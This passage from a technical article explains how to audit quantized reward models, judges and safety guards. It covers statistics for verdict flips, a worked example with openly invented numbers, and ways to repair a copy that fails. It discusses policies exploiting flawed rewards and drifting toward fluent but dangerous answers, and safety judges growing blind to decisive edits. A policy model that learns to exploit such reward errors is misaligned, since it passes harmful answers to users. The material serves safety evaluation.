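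Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors had a different distribution or that something else was also wrong. Systematic errors, like those Egashira and colleagues tested, are one possible cause, and heavy-tailed errors are another. However, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N avoids the most severe failures for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty may not.

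Compression would add its own errors to those the reward model already has. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R is α²/(4β). If compression raised β by 20 percent and left α alone, the best achievable quality and the d at which it occurs would both fall by 17 percent. A stopping point chosen with the reference evaluator would then come too late. It is not known how much either constant changes under compression. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the constants varied smoothly with reward model size, but they fine-tuned a separate language model for each size, so none was a compressed copy of another.

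### Training runs at low precision

The closest thing to a direct test is *FP8-LM*, in which Peng, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with PPO on a reward learned from human feedback, once with a BF16 training scheme and once with FP8. The FP8 policy won 72.4 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and the BF16 policy won 72.1 percent. On MT-Bench, which GPT-4 graded out of 10, the FP8 policy scored 6.04 and the BF16 policy 6.16. FP8 reduced the memory for weights by 32 percent.

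These results suggest that 8-bit training need not harm the average quality of the policy. They don't isolate the effect of the reward model's precision, because the whole training scheme changed precision. Both measures are averages over general requests, so they could hide a change in how the policy handles rare or dangerous ones.

Newer experiments mostly lower the precision of the policy and leave the reward unchanged. In *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates its responses in FP8. In the basic set-up, the optimizer updates a BF16 copy of the policy, which gives each token a slightly different probability. Qiu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned about as well with this correction as it did in BF16, but was less accurate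 without it.

The correction was not enough for a 30-billion-parameter model that routes each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks. When the model was trained in BF16 but generated text in FP8, the run crashed at around step 700. A run that used FP8 for both stayed close to the BF16 baseline. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* likewise uses 4-bit numbers for both training and generation, to keep the two versions of the policy close together.

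Low precision in the policy may even help. *QeRL* (2025) reports that 4-bit policies trained through small add-on matrices learned faster and scored higher than 16-bit ones, and suggests that rounding noise made them explore more varied responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found no difference in final quality between 4-bit and BF16 training of a 32-billion-parameter model, on five benchmarks with four runs each. It also warns that people often confuse the different uses of quantization in reinforcement learning, and that this causes considerable problems.

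That warning applies here. An accurate reward can still separate good responses from bad ones when noise in the policy changes which responses it tries, but noise in the evaluator changes which responses count as good. The ratio that Qiu and colleagues use also has no counterpart for the reward. They can compute both probabilities for a token, but correcting a compressed reward would require the reference evaluator's score, and the evaluator was compressed to avoid computing that score.

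### When coarser scores help

Compression changes some preferences that weren't worth keeping. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8. A policy trained on such scores learns to optimise for differences that don't matter, and compression does no obvious harm if it reverses the ranking of two correct answers.

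Viswanathan and colleagues reduce this oversensitivity by grouping similar scores. They score each response four times with a random 2 percent of the network's units switched off, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. Responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount go into one group and get the same whole-number reward. The table shows the effect on prompts with several equally good answers, and counts small gaps as ties.

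| Reward model | Good answers scored above bad ones, before and after | Equal answers tied, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

Viswanathan and colleagues also built a reward model that partly rewarded hedging. A policy trained on its raw scores filled its answers with "possibly", while one trained on the grouped scores converged on a plain answer. With the four existing reward models, grouping improved the trained policy by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they found no significant losses.

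Grouping sometimes only reduced the accuracy lost during training. With ArmoRM and a weak KL penalty, the policy scored 47 percent on the MATH benchmark before training, 19 percent after training with ungrouped scores, and 38 percent after training with grouped scores. One run with grouped Skywork V2 scores also failed badly. All the runs used the same starting model and GRPO, with three repeats per setting.

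This is a good argument against treating every flip as damage, but it doesn't justify rounding the weights. A reward model with 4-bit weights still combines a great many of them into each score, so its scores can take far more than 16 values. Rounding the scores at fixed cut-offs can tie two responses but can't reverse their order, whereas rounding the weights can reverse it. Suppose three responses score 2.31, 2.28 and 0.90. Rounding the scores to whole numbers gives 2, 2 and 1, which ties the first two and keeps the third last. Rounding the weights might give 2.20, 2.35 and 1.05, which reverses the first two and ties nothing.

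Scores can also become too coarse. When Viswanathan and colleagues reduced Skywork V1's scores to two levels, split at the median, the model ranked good answers above bad ones only 68 percent of the time. A group gives GRPO no training signal if every response in it has the same reward. If a judge accepts 90 percent of responses, all the responses get the same reward in 43 percent of groups of eight. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore compares judges for training by measuring both the share of tied pairs and the share of groups with a single reward.

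Grouping a compressed reward model's scores should remove many ranking flips between responses with nearly equal scores, since both would get the same reward. Grouping would not remove a shift large enough to move one kind of response into a different group, and a small shift near a boundary could change the reward by a whole step. Viswanathan and colleagues did not test their method on compressed reward models.

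## How should a compressed evaluator be audited?

A team can audit a compressed evaluator by scoring the same items with it and with the original. Within each kind of case, the team counts the verdicts that change in each direction and asks people to judge a sample of the changes. Scoring takes little effort, so most of the work is collecting and labelling the cases. No published work appears to run the whole procedure on a compressed evaluator. The table shows which steps researchers have already used on other models and which are proposals.

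| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the exact compressed file, software and settings | Published, for a chat model |
| 2. Score the same items with both versions | Published, for language models |
| 3. Re-run the reference evaluator to measure the noise floor | Published, for language models |
| 4. Count flips in each direction, by slice and by margin | Counting flips is published; this breakdown for evaluators is a proposal |
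| 5. Test whether the flips lean one way, and correct for the number of slices | Published, for language models and uncompressed reward models |
| 6. Compare calibration and decisions at the threshold | Published, mostly for language models |
| 7. Run best-of-N on fresh policy outputs and inspect the winners that differ | Proposal |
| 8. Have people label a sample of flips | Published for comparing unrelated reward models; a proposal for compressed copies |

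### Fixing the file and the rules

The audit should use the file the team will deploy, with the same software, prompt format and batch settings. Masud and Shefa's panda experiment is the best argument for this, since two 4-bit versions of one model moved in opposite directions. They also tried a shortcut, adding random noise of the same size as the rounding errors instead of rounding. The noise lowered the panda probability in all three trials, by 1 to 22 points, while rounding raised it by about 12 and 16 points. Inspecting the model's internals was no substitute either, because the internal direction associated with the preference kept about 90 percent of its original orientation under both noise and rounding.

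If a judge reasons before its verdict, the reasoning setting is part of the configuration to audit. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice until 90 percent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Compression may have different effects from fine-tuning, but a team that plans to shorten a judge's reasoning should audit the judge with the reasoning shortened.

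The team also needs to decide in advance how large a change it will accept. Finding "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety, because a small test can miss large changes. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), treats a faster version of a model as equivalent to the original only if the 90 percent interval for the change in quality lies within 0.3 rating points of zero. An evaluator audit could set similar limits, such as 1 point of accuracy overall and 3 points in any slice. Choosing these limits is a judgement that depends on what the evaluator is used for, and a guard that screens for self-harm may need tighter ones.

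The same paper checks its method on two models with a known loss of quality. The method detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the predicted sizes were off by about a factor of two. An audit can include a similar check with almost no extra work. Once the scores are in a table, the team can subtract 0.3 from the score of every cautious response in one slice and confirm that the analysis flags that slice.

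### Choosing the slices

The team should choose its slices before looking at the results, because slices chosen afterwards will always include some that look bad by chance. The six kinds of slice below are a proposal, based on where other models changed most or where a change would do the most harm.

| Slice | What to collect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each hazard category | A safe and an unsafe response to requests about, say, weapons or self-harm | The 4-bit Llama Guard 4 lost more recall on hate speech and stereotypes than on other harms |
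| Refusals of harmless requests | A helpful answer and a needless refusal | An evaluator that shifts towards refusal can look better on every hazard slice |
| Low-resource languages | Pairs written or checked by native speakers | English results did not predict losses in other languages |
| Long inputs | Long conversations in which the decisive sentence comes early | 4-bit language models lost more accuracy on long inputs |
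| Near-ties | Pairs to which the reference evaluator gives a narrow margin | Most flips happen here |
| Polished but harmful answers | A fluent answer with a dangerous error, and a plainer sound one | Small judges did worst on misleading answers |

Slices can reveal changes that the overall score misses. In Kaplan's preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, two had clearly shifted although the overall score didn't move. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and based the reported results on the new questions alone. An auditor who adds a slice later should also use fresh data. For example, if many flips involve medication doses, the auditor should collect new pairs about doses before drawing a conclusion.

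Public benchmarks provide only some of the cases an audit needs. *RewardBench 2* has 475 prompts on factuality, 495 on staying on topic, 450 on safety, 183 on mathematics, 160 on precise instructions and 102 with several equally good answers. The 450 safety prompts are a reasonable sample for safety as a whole, but dividing them among ten hazard categories would leave about 45 in each.

Similar test cases provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on each of two behaviours and paraphrased each question six ways, but counted the 30 questions as independent, not the 180 paraphrases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same for any evaluation with related questions, and calculates uncertainty from groups of questions. Translating 300 pairs into ten languages therefore doesn't produce 3,000 independent cases.

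### How many cases a slice needs

Suppose the compressed evaluator flips on a share p of the cases in a slice. The probability of seeing no flips in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a team tests n cases and finds no flips, it can be 95 percent confident that the flip rate is below about 3/n. A bound of 1 percent takes 300 cases per slice, and a bound of 0.1 percent takes 3,000. To be 95 percent confident that the 1 percent bound holds for ten slices at once, the team would need about 530 cases in each, because the allowed chance of error per slice falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and −ln 0.005 is about 5.3, which makes the bound 5.3/n.

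Requiring zero flips is a harsh rule, however. An evaluator with a true flip rate of 0.2 percent would produce at least one flip in 300 cases about 45 percent of the time. It makes more sense to report the upper bound on the flip rate that the data support. In 300 cases, one flip gives an upper bound of 1.6 percent, two give 2.1 percent and five give 3.5 percent. At 4 bits, a slice will usually contain more than five flips, and their direction then matters more than the bound.

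An audit's ability to detect whether compression causes more harmful flips than flips in the other direction depends on the number of discordant pairs, which are the cases where the original and compressed evaluators disagree. Suppose harmful flips are truly twice as common. An observed split of 10 to 5 gives p = 0.15 on a one-sided exact test, and 20 to 10 gives p = 0.049. But an audit with 30 discordant pairs would find at least 20 harmful flips only 58 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the imbalance, it needs about 58 discordant pairs, or about 106 if it divides the 5 percent significance level among ten slices of the data.

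The number of cases then depends on how often the evaluator flips:

| Flip rate in the slice | Cases needed, one slice | Cases needed, ten slices tested (per slice) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,900 | 5,300 |
| 5% | 1,160 | 2,120 |
| 10% | 580 | 1,060 |
| 25% | 232 | 424 |

A slice of 300 cases is big enough to bound a low flip rate but usually too small to detect a moderate lean. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran an uncompressed Llama model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions contained 86 percent of the flips caused by 4-bit rounding and 89 percent of those caused by an 8-bit cache.

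A reward model makes this selection easier because its margins are already known. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.3, a quarter of pairs with a margin of 0.2 flipped, so about 230 such pairs would give 58 flips. A set chosen this way overstates the flip rate in ordinary use, so the team should estimate that rate from a random sample and use the narrow-margin pairs only to test whether the flips lean in one direction.

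### Testing the direction of the flips

Kübler and colleagues' exact test compares the number of newly wrong verdicts, b, with the number of newly right ones, c. It is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which statisticians have applied to paired outcomes since 1947. Without correctness labels, b can be the number of verdicts that switch from the more cautious response to the less cautious one, and c the number that switch the other way.

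For small slices, the exact test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Four flips that all go the wrong way give p = 0.06 on the exact test and 0.03 on the mid-p test. The mid-p test is a sensible choice if missing a harmful change is worse than raising a false alarm.

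In one case from Kübler and colleagues' data, the total hides a possible problem. Across six benchmarks, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B changed 577 answers from right to wrong and 549 from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it changed 17 from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Their test for the largest drop in any single benchmark, which corrects for checking all six, gives p = 0.014. This could still be chance, since they tested 17 versions of their main models this way, but an auditor who saw such a result should collect more cases of that kind.

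Testing many slices requires a correction, because about one in twenty unaffected slices will fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of slices, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. Either method is defensible for an audit, but Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening in which people will check every flagged slice. A team that audits six compressed versions and keeps the one with the best results should test it again on new cases, because its lead may partly reflect chance.

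Auditors can run these analyses on a laptop with the free Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). It takes a table with one row per item and model, and includes McNemar's test, permutation tests, both corrections, confidence intervals for related cases and sample-size calculations. Auditors can enter the original and compressed evaluators as two models and mark the slice in the "subset" column.

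### Using the scores as well as the verdicts

McNemar's test ignores how far each score moved. For a reward model, a paired permutation test on the margins uses more of the data. The auditor defines each margin as the cautious response's score minus the other's, and subtracts the reference margin from the compressed one. The result is d from the flip formula, and its average over a slice estimates the shift μ. To see how large an average could arise by chance, the computer randomly reverses the signs of the differences and recalculates the average, say 9,999 times. If k of those averages are at least as extreme as the observed one, then

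p = (k + 1) / (9,999 + 1).

Kübler and colleagues measured the benefit of keeping full scores on a benchmark that grades written answers from 0 to 1. For an 8-bit model, the permutation test gave p = 0.0014 with full scores, compared with 0.047 when they first reduced each grade to pass or fail. A test on margins also works when the reference evaluator mostly favours one side. Unbiased errors may then flip more verdicts one way than the other, but the average of d stays near zero.

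If the evaluator gives several randomly sampled verdicts on each item, the auditor should average each item's verdicts before testing for significance. Kübler and colleagues give the extreme case of repeating an identical run a hundred times, which adds no information but would make even a trivial difference look significant if every run were counted separately.

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied a test of this kind to reward models. They asked whether a model becomes less sure of the right answer when the wording or format of a prompt or response changes. For each pair, they calculated the Bradley-Terry confidence σ(margin) before and after the change, then ran a permutation test on the differences. They calculated the effect size by dividing the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops. A model fails only if the drop is statistically significant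 and the effect size exceeds a tolerance set in advance.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models under ten kinds of change. On chat prompts, translating the responses significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the models, while adding emphasis such as quotation marks to the prompt did so in only 2. They corrected for the ten tests with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg method that sets a more lenient threshold for groups of tests in which real effects seem common.

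They then took five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly, and used each to train one policy on ordinary text and another on altered text. The worse a reward model's audit result, the more often the policy trained on altered text lost to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This is encouraging evidence that an audit can predict trouble in training, though choosing the best and worst models probably made the correlation stronger than it would be for ten typical ones.

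A simple proposal for adapting the method to compression is to keep the text fixed and compare the reference evaluator's confidence with the compressed evaluator's. Dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial change look large. If compression lowered every confidence by about 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.001, the effect size would be 2, which is very large, so the auditor should also report the average change. The test may also flag a uniform shrinking of the margins, which affects calibration but not best-of-N selection.

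For a guard model, the team should also compare missed harms and false alarms at the current threshold, and compare calibration error separately for harmful and harmless texts. If the compressed guard fails, the team can fit a new threshold on half of the labelled cases and test it on the other half. Testing it on the cases used to fit it would make the new threshold look better than it is.

### Fresh outputs and the largest disagreements

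Benchmark pairs are a poor substitute for the responses an evaluator will see in use. Indirect evidence for this comes from models that write text. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*, tuned the rounding of vision-language models either on fixed texts or on texts the quantized model had written. When they tested on the model's own texts, the second approach brought the quantized model closer to the original, by 31 percent with one rounding method and 43 percent with another. An evaluator reads texts written by the policy rather than its own, and the policy changes during training.

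Step 7 therefore uses new responses from the current policy. The team might sample 16 responses to each of 300 prompts and have the reference and compressed evaluators each choose a winner for every prompt. Where the winners differ, someone should read them side by side, because these are the changes that would reach users or enter the training data. The team can also measure how often the winners differ and how much lower the reference evaluator scores the compressed version's choices, and check whether those choices share some feature, such as a missing warning. After the policy has trained for a while, the team should repeat this step with its new responses.

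People can read only a few hundred pairs, so it helps to choose informative ones. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, select the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. For reward models A and B and two responses to the same prompt, the disagreement is

D = |(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|,

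after rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. They compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts with five responses each. Taking the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairs of models left 450 comparisons to label, instead of all 10,000. The ranking of the models barely changed when they used five disagreements for each pair of models instead of 100.

If A is a reference evaluator and B its compressed copy, D without the rescaling is the size of d, so the auditor already has it. The largest values aren't always the most useful, because if compression shrinks all margins, the pairs with the widest margins will top the list even though the order within each pair hasn't changed. A better list for auditing compression includes only the flips, ranked by D.

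A list of the largest disagreements is good for finding faults but can't measure how common they are. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in *RewardBench 2*, at 84.1 percent, but came last in Luo and colleagues' comparison, where it agreed with the labels on 24.9 percent of the contested pairs. Luo and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks may overstate its robustness. Part of the gap must come from how the pairs were selected, since every contested pair is one where another reward model disagreed strongly. An audit therefore needs people to label two samples of flips: the largest disagreements, to look for patterns, and a random sample from each slice and direction, to estimate how many flips do harm.

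Labellers should judge the flipped pairs without knowing which version preferred which response, and "equally good" should be an option. Their judgments matter because the reference evaluator and the benchmark labels also contain mistakes. If people agree with the compressed version as often as with the reference, even a large number of flips may be harmless. A strong language model could help with the first pass. On 200 of Luo and colleagues' contested pairs, three language models each agreed with the majority of three researchers 92.5 to 94.5 percent of the time. Those pairs involved general questions, so people should still label the safety cases themselves.

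### A worked audit

Suppose a team wants to train with a 4-bit copy of its reward model. All the numbers here are invented. Before testing, the team decides that the audit must rule out an overall loss of more than 1 point of accuracy. A slice fails if its corrected p-value is below 0.05 and it has lost more than 2 points. It passes if the 90 percent interval rules out a loss of 3 points, and otherwise stays unresolved.

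The team scores 4,800 labelled pairs with both versions. It also runs the reference evaluator again with other batch sizes, and records the largest number of flips between any two runs. The interval for the change in accuracy is

(c − b)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c)/n.

| Slice | Pairs | Right to wrong (b) | Wrong to right (c) | Flips on re-run | Change in points (90% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
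| Ordinary requests | 2,400 | 52 | 60 | 17 | +0.3 (−0.4 to +1.1) | 0.80 |
| Dangerous chemicals | 400 | 10 | 9 | 3 | −0.3 (−2.0 to +1.5) | 0.50 |
| Self-harm | 400 | 9 | 10 | 2 | +0.3 (−1.5 to +2.0) | 0.68 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 400 | 12 | 13 | 4 | +0.3 (−1.8 to +2.3) | 0.65 |
| Low-resource languages | 400 | 17 | 13 | 4 | −1.0 (−3.3 to +1.3) | 0.29 |
| Long inputs | 400 | 11 | 10 | 3 | −0.3 (−2.1 to +1.6) | 0.50 |
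| Polished but harmful answers | 400 | 31 | 9 | 4 | −5.5 (−8.1 to −2.9) | 0.0003 |
| All | 4,800 | 142 | 124 | 37 | −0.4 (−0.9 to +0.2) | 0.15 |

The reference evaluator is right on 4,032 pairs, or 84.0 percent, and the compressed one on 4,014, or 83.6 percent. The interval for the difference excludes a loss of more than 1 point, so the compressed evaluator passes on overall accuracy, and a team that checked only accuracy would deploy it.

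The compressed evaluator fails on one slice, polished but harmful answers, where accuracy falls from 60.0 to 54.5 percent. The p-value is about 0.002 after Holm's correction for seven slices, and the 40 flips are ten times the noise floor. Of the 31 pairs that went from right to wrong, 22 had a reference margin below 0.3, 8 had one between 0.3 and 0.6, and one had a wider margin. These were mostly close calls, but random errors on close calls should have flipped about as many pairs the other way, and only 9 flipped from wrong to right.

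In this slice, the sound answer's margin over the polished one falls by an average of 0.15, and none of the 9,999 random sign reversals produces so large a change (p = 0.0001). In every other slice, the average change is within 0.02 of zero.

Next, the team samples 16 fresh responses to each of 300 health and safety questions. The compressed and reference evaluators pick different winners for 84 of the questions. The compressed version's choices are only 0.04 worse on average by the reference evaluator's scores. But in 25 of the 84 cases, exactly one of the two winners contains a dangerous error. The compressed version picks the dangerous response in 19 of those cases and the reference picks it in 6 (p = 0.007).

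Finally, two people label the 40 flips in the failed slice without knowing which version preferred which answer. They agree with the reference evaluator on 28 pairs and with the compressed one on 9, and rate the answers in the other 3 as equally good. The imbalance remains with the new labels (p = 0.001), so the original labels did not cause it.

The team rejects the file as a training reward because training with it would push a policy slightly but consistently towards fluent answers with dangerous errors. The result for low-resource languages is unresolved, since a loss of 3 points is still possible. Doubling that slice to 800 pairs would narrow the interval to about 1.6 points either side, enough to pass it if the measured loss stayed near 1 point.

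## When is a compressed evaluator fit to deploy, and what can be done if it is not?

A compressed evaluator is fit to deploy when the errors that compression adds are acceptable for its job and the savings justify the remaining risk. A copy that is good enough to grade a benchmark may be a poor source of training rewards. If a copy fails its audit, the simplest repair is to use more bits. Engineers can also protect particular weights, change the calibration data, retrain the copy, or send close decisions to the original. Most of the evidence for these other repairs comes from models that are not evaluators.

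### What each job can tolerate

| Job | Most damaging error | How a team would notice | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | A consistent preference for one kind of response | By testing the trained policy on that kind of case | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| Best-of-N selection | Overrating some of the top responses | By comparing the winners with the original's | Select again, if the team kept all N responses |
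| Grading benchmarks | Different error rates for the models under comparison | By regrading a sample | Regrade saved responses and correct the published result |
| Live filter | Missed harms in one category | Users complain about false alarms but seldom report misses | Switch back to the original |

Training rewards need the strictest standard because their errors can remain in the policy. A policy that has learned to leave out safety warnings will keep doing so after the team deletes the reward model, and the behaviour can spread if another model trains on the policy's responses. Random flips usually do less harm in training, so a team can accept some of them, but it should reject a copy whose flips favour harmful responses in any slice. Compression also often saves little memory, such as 4 percent of the total in the earlier example with four models. Unless memory is short or the evaluator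 is much larger than the policy, it makes more sense to leave the reward model uncompressed.

Flips matter less for benchmark totals, because those in opposite directions cancel out. The main danger is changing judges partway through a series of tests. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, graded the same answers to financial questions with two different judge models. Replacing one judge with the other raised the scores by 4 to 15 points, but every significant difference between calibration datasets stayed significant and in the same direction. A compressed copy should differ less from its original than two unrelated judges differ from each other. Even so, a team that switches to a compressed judge should regrade its old responses before putting old and new scores in the same table.

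A judge can also look more reliable as it gets worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, gave seven judges scientific claims with small edits. When an edit changed only the style or format, the judges kept 94.5 percent of their verdicts, as they should. But when an edit made a claim go beyond its evidence, according to human annotators, they changed only 31.9 percent of their verdicts, and when an edit removed a hedge such as "may", they changed only 21 percent. If compression made a judge even less sensitive to such details, its verdicts would become more stable. An audit therefore needs some pairs of inputs that differ in one decisive detail.

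Switching to a compressed evaluator is easiest to reverse in live filters, but switching back does nothing about harmful messages that have already got through. A team can reduce that risk by running both versions on live traffic for a while and letting only the original block messages. Cases where the two disagree show what the switch would have changed, though the team has to run two filters during the test.

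### More bits, or more bits where they matter

The repairs differ in how directly researchers have tested them:

| Repair | Tested on | Were these evaluators? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits instead of 4 | Llama Guard 4 and many language models | Yes, in part |
| Full precision for safety-relevant weights | Three chat models | No |
| Calibration texts that match the task | Language models | No |
| Quantization-aware training with distillation | A guard for phones, taught by a larger guard | Yes |
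| Sending close calls to the original | Search models | No |

Going from 4 to 8 bits is the first thing to try. The FP8 version of Llama Guard 4 roughly matched the original's average recall, while the W4A16 version fell slightly short.

If 8 bits take too much memory, engineers can keep only the most important weights at higher precision. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, choose these weights by measuring how strongly each one affects the model's loss on safety examples and on ordinary ones:

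safety score = I_safe − β × I_general.

Each I is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The safety examples are harmful requests. The constant β, which is 1 in the main tests, sets how much the ordinary examples count. A weight gets a high score if it matters more for safety than for general ability. Al Hakim and colleagues calculate a fairness score the same way, from stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and add it to the safety score. They then keep the 60 percent of weights with the highest combined scores at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

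They tested the method on harmful requests in three languages. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for some of the combinations.

| Model and language | Original | 4-bit AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
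| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

In Korean, the repaired Llama model gave more than four times as many safe answers as the original, so the method did much more than restore the original behaviour. The protected weights keep their original values, so protecting them can't explain the increase by itself. Unless the tests differed in some other way, the increase must come from rounding the other 40 percent of the weights. Extra caution may be welcome in a chat model, but an evaluator that changed this much would no longer be a faithful copy of the original.

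The method also didn't improve Llama's results on SafetyBench, whose multiple-choice questions about safety are closer to an evaluator's task. The original model answered 76.5 percent correctly, the plain 4-bit version 75.9 percent and the protected version 75.7 percent. With only 20 percent of weights protected, accuracy fell to 73.8 percent, although this version stores more bits than the plain one.

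The effects of compression on refusals and on judgement can differ even more. When Al Hakim and colleagues rounded the same Llama model with GPTQ, its SafetyBench accuracy fell to 34.7 percent, but its rate of harmful answers on another test rose only from 6.1 to 6.7 percent. A fault in the set-up may have contributed to the drop in accuracy, since von Rad and colleagues found almost no loss of knowledge with the same model and method. Either way, testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is a poor substitute for testing whether it can recognise them.

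Keeping 60 percent of weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 also takes more memory than plain 8-bit quantization, with an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. Two 8-bit methods also stayed closer to the original Llama model in the same tests, with 13.3 and 14.6 percent safe answers in Korean. Protecting 20 percent of the weights takes an average of 6.4 bits, so only the versions that protect a smaller share of the weights save memory compared with 8-bit quantization.

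An engineer could adapt the idea to a reward model by measuring the effect on the score margin m directly. If rounding changes weight θᵢ by a small amount δᵢ, the margin changes by approximately

d ≈ Σ (∂m/∂θᵢ) × δᵢ.

The weights to protect are those for which the product of the two terms is typically large on safety pairs. Unlike the published score, this product accounts for how far rounding moves each weight. It is a proposal, and the approximation becomes less accurate as the rounding errors grow.

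### Better calibration texts, or more training

Changing the calibration texts doesn't increase the memory needed to run the evaluator. Ye and colleagues compared two general collections, WikiText and C4, with a mixture of financial tasks of about the same total length as calibration texts. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on numerical questions, in percentage points.

| Method | Lost with WikiText | Regained with financial texts |
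|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights pruned | 18.3 | 8.6 |
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 40.8 | 8.1 |

Matching texts helped most where compression had done a lot of damage. Across two model families, the rank correlation between damage and recovery was 0.74. Part of that correlation arises because both quantities subtract the WikiText score, so an unusually low score on WikiText increases both. But chance can't explain losses of 18 and 41 points, and when Ye and colleagues repeated the pruning tests with three other samples of WikiText, the financial texts did better in all 36 comparisons. Replacing WikiText with C4 brought no consistent gain.

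The new texts corrected 53 percent of the errors that compression had introduced, but only 16 percent of those that the original model had also made. A team compressing an evaluator wants the same pattern, since it usually aims to recover the reference evaluator's verdicts.

For a guard, matching texts would include harmful and harmless conversations in every language it has to cover. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests, rounding tended to harm safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English, so the texts should include some in those languages. Neither study tested whether adding them helps. The closest evidence is Yang and colleagues' finding that calibrating on uncertain cases made quantized models more like their originals. The audit then needs cases that were not used for calibration.

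Quantization-aware training can correct more errors because it adjusts the weights, but it can also create new ones. Al Hakim and colleagues cite two studies in which this training harmed chat models' safety more than rounding after training did. They link this to earlier work showing that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

Distillation offers a way to reduce that risk in an evaluator. The original can score any text, so a team can train the copy on thousands of safety pairs without collecting new human labels. For a reward model, a suitable loss is

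loss = (m_copy − m_original)²,

averaged over the pairs. It ignores a shift that affects both responses equally, and penalises a loss of margin in any slice that the training pairs cover. A guard with a fixed threshold should match the original's log-odds instead, so that the loss also counts such shifts.

Fedorov and colleagues' guard model for phones shows that the combination can work, but they did not measure how often the student gave the same verdicts as its uncompressed version. The training also takes far more memory than the compressed copy will save. By the earlier accounting, training a 7-billion-parameter copy alongside its frozen original takes 126 GB, though the training is done only once.

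### Sending close calls to the original

Most flips occur on close calls, so a system can let the compressed copy decide the clear cases and send the rest to the original. If the copy costs a fraction c of what the original costs per case, and the system sends on a share f of the cases, the total cost is (c + f) times that of using the original for everything. This saves money if f is less than 1 − c.

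Suppose a service checks 10 million 500-token messages a day. DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page lists the guard in BF16 at $0.18 per million tokens, which comes to $900 a day. The other numbers in this example are invented. The 4-bit copy costs half as much. The margin is the log-odds of "unsafe" measured from the threshold, and is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Rounding adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3.

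| Messages the original checks | Share of messages | Verdicts that differ from the original's | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
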